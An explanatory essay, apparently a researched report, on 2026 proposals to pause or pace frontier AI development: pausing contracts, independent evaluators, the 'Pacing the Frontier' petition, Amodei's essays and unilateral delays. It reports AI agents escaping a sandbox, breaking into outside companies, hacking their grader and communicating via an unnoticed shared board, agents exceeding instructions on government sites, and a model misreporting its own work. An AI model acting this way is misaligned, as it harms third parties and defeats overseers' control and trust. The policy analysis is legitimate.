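The parties must also decide how far companies that are behind may advance. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 proposal on LessWrong for an enforceable pause, distinguishes between freezing each company at its current level and letting the others catch up with the leader. Letting them catch up would be fairer to B and C but makes little sense after a failed test, since they would be building the capability that A had to stop working on. A freeze avoids that but preserves A's lead, so B and C may suspect A of exaggerating the danger.

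### Keeping the tests honest

Developers who test their own models can make a failing result less likely by training a model on questions like those in the test, or by making little effort to draw out its abilities. Alaga and Schuett address this in the contract and auditor versions of their scheme by having a third party run the tests. That helps only if the third party is free to report failures. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outside evaluators should neither take payment from the company nor answer to it, which would rule out an evaluator that each developer hires for itself. They also point out that evaluators today can warn developers but cannot stop them. A pausing contract would give the evaluator's verdict some force, because developers would have agreed in advance to pause when a model fails.

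Developers may also prefer not to test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose A suspects that its model would fail. If A skips the test, all three companies release their models and A loses $4.5 billion. If A tests the model and pauses, it loses $1 billion if both rivals also pause and $6 billion if neither does. Testing is worthwhile only if A thinks there is at least a 30% chance that both rivals will pause. A believable agreement to pause together therefore makes companies more willing to test, while a promise to pause even if rivals don't makes them less willing. The auditor version also requires tests of every frontier model, so A cannot skip the test, although it may still try to influence the result.

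A company that is behind could have the opposite incentive. If C were waiting three months for new chips anyway, a pause would barely delay it but would hold back A and B. C might then report a borderline result as a failure. This is another reason to let an independent evaluator, rather than the developer, decide whether a model has failed.

### Ending the pause

Alaga and Schuett would end a pause when developers meet safety thresholds, rather than on a set date. Someone still has to judge whether the thresholds have been met. If the companies must agree unanimously, one that benefits from the delay can block the others. If a majority is enough, two companies in a hurry can outvote a third that is worried. An auditor or regulator would avoid both problems, but would need the expertise to judge new safeguards and would face heavy pressure from companies losing money every week.

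Some proposals for longer pauses take the decision away from companies. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe. Those conditions suit a ban on the most powerful systems imaginable, but they would take far too long to meet when the aim is to fix one failed model. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which AI safety institutes would decide when the risks had become unacceptable and development had to pause. Another option is to fix the length of the first pause and set up a body at the start to define the conditions for resuming.

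Development may also speed up sharply after a pause, because companies could keep buying chips, collecting data and planning experiments while their training runs are on hold. Suppose a run would take six months on a company's present computers, and the company doubles its computing power during a six-month pause. The run would then take three months, so the pause would delay its completion by only three months instead of six. All the companies would also resume at once, each eager to make up for lost sales. Limiting the size of the first runs would reduce the rush, but it would also prolong the restriction and the temptation to cheat.

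Growing computing power also makes a pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries in which growing computing power lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In its example, the countries could sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extended this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extended it to 31.8. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but three-month pauses would be much easier to sustain than an open-ended halt.

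### Registries and staff pledges

Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each state in advance what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two companies that each expected the other to act first. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. With a $2 billion bond in place, A would not have to sue B for damages, but somebody would still have to discover that B had carried on.

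The registry may be easier to start than a pausing agreement because each company chooses its own response. That freedom is also its main weakness, since a company could file a plan with a trigger so extreme that it would never have to stop. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers because vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors.

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race?*, a proposal from May 2026, relies on employees instead. Researchers would pledge to stop working on capabilities, perhaps by walking out or doing only safety work, once enough of their colleagues at each leading lab had made the same pledge. This suits people who want to stop but are afraid of doing so alone. A website would show how many had pledged at each organisation without naming the organisations. A company would also find it hard to hide a training run from the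 people it needed to carry it out. But the pledge would need enough support at every lab on the list, which might include Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as well as the American companies, and employees who kept their word could lose their jobs.

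## The 2026 calls for a joint slowdown

The 2023 pause letter was an attempt to persuade AI companies from outside. In 2026 the calls came from people who worked at those companies, and in some cases ran them. Most of them made it a condition that their rivals slow down too.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, published evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

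Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Mythos what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the answers and preferred Mythos's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic's models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude could often avoid a mistake but was not yet a better judge of research than Anthropic's staff, and these results rely on Claude grading its own answers.

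If AI does take over research, coming first will be worth more, because the company with the best model can use it to build the next one. In RAND's model of two competing countries, a bigger gap between the prizes for first and second place made a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

Favaro and Clark thought slowing down would probably be good, as long as it did not simply let the least cautious developers catch up. They wanted the world to have the option of pausing, and they wanted systems that would let each developer confirm that the others had stopped. They wrote that if such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

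This is much weaker than a promise. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone four months earlier, and now it only predicted what it would do under conditions that nobody could yet meet. A company in an assurance game might say this sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say it too without giving anything up, because it would not have to act on the offer until someone had built a way to check.

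Favaro and Clark acknowledged that this would be hard. Well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and prove to each other that they had. Somebody would have to decide what started the pause, what ended it and who settled disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that carried on in secret could take the lead. The US and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but arrangements like that took decades to build. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down.

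Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, suggested a rule that Anthropic could adopt immediately. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, he said the company with the top model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He said Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard did not want to slow AI's self-improvement, but he objected that Anthropic's conduct did not match its concern. He thought his rule would stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rule might do more to reduce the reward for coming first, since competitors could use the leader's best tool.

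### An escape and a petition

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. Axios reported that they reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of their cybersecurity skills.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a longer-running failure of supervision. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its training.

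A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

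The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research became automated, The Next Web reported. They did not ask anyone to stop. The work would give governments and companies a way to gain time if AI began to improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories also said that intense competitive pressure discouraged any company or country from acting alone.

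A request for tools is easier to sign than a request for a pause, because the tools don't restrict an employer until they exist and someone decides to use them. Still, each company could now see that senior people at its rivals shared its worries. That reassurance is useful in an assurance game, although only a few of the signatories had any say over when their employers released models.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the petition, rejected the suspicion that it was meant to hype products or obtain rules that would keep competitors out. He knew some of the other signatories and believed they were sincere. He may well be right about them, but sincere people can also support rules that benefit their employer.

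By early September Pachocki had gone further than the petition. He wrote that no lab had made enough progress on monitoring AI systems and on alignment (getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend) to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

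### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the fullest argument for slowing down yet from the head of a frontier developer. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents, which had acted like a fanatical collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

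Amodei competes with OpenAI, but he thought every frontier developer should behave as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. Similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

By pacing, he meant that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm it. Training would continue. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

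- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors, for example from the research organisation METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
- Coordination among democracies: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, Amodei noted, and would need government support.
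- Global coordination: the US and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators provide evidence and do not directly slow a company down, which is partly why it can admit them even if its rivals do not. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", Amodei wrote, in a line highlighted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. If evaluators at every company could report whether it was keeping to an agreed pace, the companies would have the kind of information that makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But the agreed pace would come from the second step, and Anthropic did not commit to any particular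 limit.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn a great deal from how they go wrong. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spent it on alignment.

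Gan's results depended on the same assumption. In his main calibration, one year of safety research removes 64% of the hazard. If each year removed that share of the remaining hazard, two years would remove 87%. Amodei's analogy gives some reason to think the real figure could be far lower. If models from 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about those of 2026, today's models may be a poor guide to much more capable successors. But today's models already cheat and deceive, so researchers can at least study the kinds of failure that worry them.

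Amodei was probably too quick to dismiss the case for a pause in 2023. The signers of that year's open letter wanted time to write shared safety rules, and writing them doesn't require a highly capable model. In 2026 he also wanted time for the public to deliberate about AI, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

### What the other leaders agreed to

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared, but they did not all promise something.

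| | What he endorsed | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | All three steps | Embedded evaluators, whatever rivals do |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to pace the frontier | Evaluators with employee-like access |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | Amodei's position in general | Nothing |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | The direction, with details to refine | Nothing |

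In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He called the evaluators a great idea and said "we will do the same", with more details to follow soon. His post gave no date for their arrival and no limit on how fast OpenAI would advance.

Musk replied "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk competes with Anthropic but also earns money from its growth, because it is a major customer for his data centres.

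Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, listed him among the AI company heads who had agreed. But Hassabis had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August to focus on a drug-discovery company, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), so his approval did not commit Google to anything. Parekh also listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as a dissenter.

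Two companies had promised to let evaluators in, but none of the four men had promised to slow down by any stated amount. Their agreement in principle, like the answers Hassabis and Amodei gave in January, does not show which game the companies are playing.

The companies also needed support from the US government, at least for the legally difficult parts of the second step. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), President Trump rejected pacing because it would give China a competitive advantage, and on 14 September he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech observed that three days later, neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had endorsed. Rivals could have judged the two men's commitment better from that silence than from their posts.

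### Whether pacing favours the leaders

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case to "stop open source" and to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. Anthropic had already denied part of this. In July it did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, and three days later it published its own position. According to Willison, it said it had never advocated banning these models, but it wanted a crackdown on companies that copy models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs.

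However, rules can hurt open-weight developers without banning their models. On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones if they proved unsafe. A company that sells access to a closed model can add safeguards later or withdraw it. The maker of an open-weight model can't do either once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. A closed model might therefore pass a strict test that an equally capable open one would fail. Blocking the open model would be reasonable if it could help someone build a biological weapon, but much harder to justify if its capabilities were ordinary.

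Limits on the rate of progress can also protect whoever is ahead. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on a capability scale, a follower's scores 80, and both gain 10 points a month. The follower will reach 100 in two months. If an agreement limits both to 5 points a month, that will take four months, and the leader will sell the better product the whole time. If the agreement limits only the leader to 5 points a month, the follower will catch up after four months.

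Pacing does not have to entrench the leading companies, but they will prefer a version that does. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. That should reassure companies that have an advantage, but it is less appealing to those hoping to overtake them, who would also have to agree.

### Who should set the pace

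Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself at all. He accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but thought it came second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He also thought that all the proposals benefited Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which gives his view some support.

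Karpf was especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, Karpf expected the arrangement to be closer to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He pointed out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if they earn the same, their pay will probably come from people with a large stake in the company.

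Amodei also proposed binding rules. He called on governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier companies, and Heck's law would let officials block a model. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposed principles for legislation. Karpf's narrower complaint is harder to answer. He said Anthropic supports regulation only when it would gain an edge, for instance by making competitors adopt tests and audits it already uses. Anthropic would have to change little to comply with such a law. The law could still make the industry safer, provided someone other than Anthropic judged whether Anthropic's practices were good enough to impose on everyone.

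Karpf preferred to use powers the government already has. He cited Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had argued that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Liability changes a company's payoffs without any agreement among competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem and the suspicion of self-interest. Liability is less effective against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

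### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei limited his proposal. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead and would then run the risks that American companies had taken care to avoid. Amodei feared that even if nothing went wrong, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In December he said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

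Suppose Chinese developers would need six months to reach the level of today's best American models, and they keep working at full speed. If American companies stop completely, the Chinese developers catch up in six months. If American companies work at half speed, the Chinese developers take twelve months to catch up, but the American companies do only six months' worth of work in that time. Either way, the American companies end up six months behind their original schedule. They can spread the delay over a longer period, but if the total exceeds their lead, Chinese developers will overtake them.

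American companies could gain more time if their Chinese rivals also slowed down. Chinese developers may depend partly on methods that American companies discover, or on training with the outputs of American models, so an American slowdown might slow them too. If they fell to 80% of their old speed when the Americans fell to 50%, they would need 20 months to catch up, and the Americans would have delayed progress by 10 months instead of 6. Restrictions on chips could have a similar effect.

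The length of America's lead matters a great deal, but there is no agreed way to measure it. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April, it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. That estimate was not specific to Chinese companies, which might need longer. But if it is roughly right for them, America's lead could allow a slowdown of at most about a year, the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei wanted. The lead may also be shrinking, since Axios described Chinese open-weight models in July as closing the gap.

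The lead in computing power may last longer. Anthropic calls the democracies' advantage substantial and computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. It has an interest in saying so, because this view supports export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. Bauschard cites estimates that the US has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but data centres vary so much in size that the count is only a rough guide to how much training each country could do. A follower may also need less computing power, because it can skip the leader's failed experiments.

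Bauschard agreed with Amodei that the US could not simply stop while China continued, but he thought Amodei had not shown that a Chinese lead would bring military domination. To turn a better model into drones, China would also need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, and the US would have defences of its own. If military power depends on all of these, a country could let its lead in models shrink, or even lose it briefly, without being dominated. The US could then safely slow down for longer than Amodei's rule allows.

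Bauschard also thought the essay contradicted itself, because Amodei warned that advanced AI might escape human control but assumed that China's AI would obey the state. Bauschard added that a large American lead might provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent. He cited a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American companies' work if it believed they were close to AGI. Other critics thought Amodei was too soft on China, including Leavy (2026), who sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

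Open-weight models would be a problem even if China signed an agreement. Its government could order companies to stop training more capable models, but nobody can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded. Once an open-weight model can help with a serious cyberattack, a slowdown among closed developers no longer keeps that ability from attackers. The slowdown could still reduce the dangers that come only from more advanced systems, such as the stronger swarm Amodei described.

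A slowdown longer than the lead over China would require China's cooperation, and Amodei's essay made that harder to obtain. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry rejected the plan, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) made much the same accusation from the American side. Export controls may well lengthen the lead and so give democracies more time for a slowdown among themselves. But they also give China a reason to see the proposal as an attempt to keep it behind, and to doubt that the US would share any benefits of a global agreement.

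The prospects for such an agreement could improve. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses limited hope for domestic regulation and less for international restraint. But it adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on this scale before when they wanted something badly enough.

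## How much one company can achieve by slowing down alone

While the heads of AI companies were calling for a joint slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work on their own. Their delays help test two opposing claims. The employees who signed July's petition said that competitive pressure discouraged any company from acting alone, and Anthropic had worried in June that slowing down might only let less cautious developers catch up. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former "AI czar", says companies are free to slow down whenever they like and have good business reasons to.

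### What the two companies held back

OpenAI was the first to pause training, in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety. In late September it paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that, in one case, agents went beyond their instructions when they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

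On 28 September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that it had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The company said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers probably waited two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

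On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. He said the delay did not follow any incident. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research into more capable ones.

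Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic sacrificed by pausing pretraining for six weeks. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, wondered if Anthropic had just finished pretraining models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could settle the question if they are free to publish what they see.

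### How six weeks can shrink to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used for his model, estimated how long Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing better methods on smaller models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn. The finished model should therefore be better than one started in November. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of using the new model to speed up its research.

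Suppose the new AI model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than the current one does (the percentages here are not from Lifland's model). By working without it for 42 days, the company loses 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5 days of research. If the new model made research 50% faster, the company would lose 21 days. So the result depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up research compared with the one before it. It would also be larger if every later training run started six weeks late.

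The 14-day wait is shorter than the six-week delay but could achieve more, because Anthropic would repeat it with every frontier model. The company's researchers would get each model later, which would also delay the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates for both. The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model.

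| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Even these delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, a company waiting to use its newest model keeps using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model from January 2027.

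A 37-day delay at Anthropic gives the world the full 37 days only if no other company reaches the same capabilities first. If a rival is three weeks behind and does not wait, the delay postpones superintelligence by three weeks at most. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which would slow the research itself.

A delay can also be useful because of what the company does during it. If Anthropic delays training its next model to make it much harder to steal, that protection is valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would have.

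### Can a company afford to slow down alone?

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks told the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. According to Bolt (2026) in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, his point is that the companies don't need permission from anyone in Washington to slow down.

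In an interview summarized in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Sacks added that the two companies form a duopoly, ahead of everyone else in market share, revenue growth and model quality. He said they should put safety, reliability and predictability first because that is a company's basic responsibility, not as a way to extract exemptions from antitrust law or liability.

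A company can decide by itself to delay a model. Directors have wide legal discretion to do so, and a decision that a company really makes alone involves no agreement with a competitor. In the Astra case, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because few customers want an assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions.

How much a company loses by slowing down alone is harder to judge. In an essay published a few hours after Amodei's, OpenAI's leaders said their September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives no figure. Altman had said that month that the shift towards safety would be costly but worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

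Anthropic's investors did not seem alarmed. Its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The week before, they had dipped below their offer price of $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly because Amodei proposed new laws at the same time, but it does not support the idea that shareholders immediately punish a company for caution. Any commercial cost will appear when the next model reaches customers late.

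Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses almost half of that lead. Amodei's figure is compatible with Lifland's estimate because Amodei is counting the time until Anthropic has a new model, while Lifland is counting the time until dangerous capabilities arrive. But the delay looks like a poor trade, since Anthropic could give its competitors a six-week opening in the market and postpone the danger by only a few days.

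Neither company's delay appears to have led a rival to announce a matching one. Two months after OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic put off its training run, but Amodei gave his own reasons for it. On 30 November OpenAI responded to the same worries with *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for all developers that calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

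OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It did not specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It said shared rules were necessary so that cautious developers would not be left behind. OpenAI had paused its training and scrapped a finished model, and still thought that going first put a company at a disadvantage.

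Both claims are therefore too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a leading developer can survive a delay of several weeks, even without a promise from its rivals. If it turns out that a company loses little by being careful alone, then in an assurance game it needs less confidence in its rivals. But nobody has tried a delay of six months or a year, which would put a company's lead at much greater risk.

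Sacks's business reasons also apply more strongly to some dangers than to others. Customers can notice when a model lies to them, but they are unlikely to notice that a company is using an unreleased model to build its successor too quickly, and they may not pay extra for the company to wait. The 14-day wait therefore has the weakest commercial justification of the steps Anthropic announced.

### The race to the top

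Amodei thinks a single company can achieve more than it does through its own delays, because other companies copy it. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to adopt them.

Amodei's evidence comes mostly from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

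This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision. Other companies may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

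Altman's same-day promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is the best recent example of one company following another's lead. But he may have had other motives, since OpenAI was under heavy pressure after its agents' attacks.

Competition for recruits is more likely to spread cheap practices than expensive ones. Suppose a practice attracts 20 researchers a year and a company values each of them at $5 million. A rival would willingly spend $20 million on evaluators to compete for those researchers. But if a company the size of Anthropic lost a tenth of its revenue during a six-week delay, it would lose about $800 million, far more than the $100 million the recruits are worth. This may be why Altman promised evaluators so quickly, while no rival seems to have matched Anthropic's delay.

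Amodei admits that a company has more influence on others if it leads, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races at once, one towards good practice and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the extra speed. He also points out that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second place, though with less influence.

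By Gan's figure, a year of safety research removes 64% of the hazard, so six months would remove roughly 40%. If Anthropic's position at the front brought dangerous systems forward by six months, the practices its rivals copied would have to remove that same 40% just to make up for the lost research time. For three months, they would have to remove about 23%. Nobody knows how much Anthropic has sped up its competitors, or how much safer it has made them.

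The usual defence of staying in front is that someone worse would take Anthropic's place. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with guessed probabilities. If Anthropic thinks a fast race has an 80% chance of going well when it wins and 60% when a rival wins, stopping alone would be a bad bet. But OpenAI could believe the same about itself. Both companies would then have a reason to keep racing, and at least one would be wrong about which was the safer winner.

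### What Amodei wants from the law

Amodei's second essay proposes five principles for legislation, covering what he thinks voluntary action cannot secure:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
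- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** companies observe the 60-to-90-day wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.
- **Pacing the frontier:** Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

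He describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Anthropic already lets evaluators in, but it cannot make its competitors do the same. The speed limit shows more clearly how far Anthropic will go alone, because the wait he wants for everyone is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

He would also let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined process meant to avoid arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that the government can use it without contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing risk is still too weak.

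Amodei partly agrees with Sacks on liability. He wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. But neither he nor Mowshowitz thinks the threat of lawsuits is enough by itself. Strict product liability rules take effect in Europe on 9 December, according to Constantin's article on Sacks. They will provide some evidence on how well liability works.

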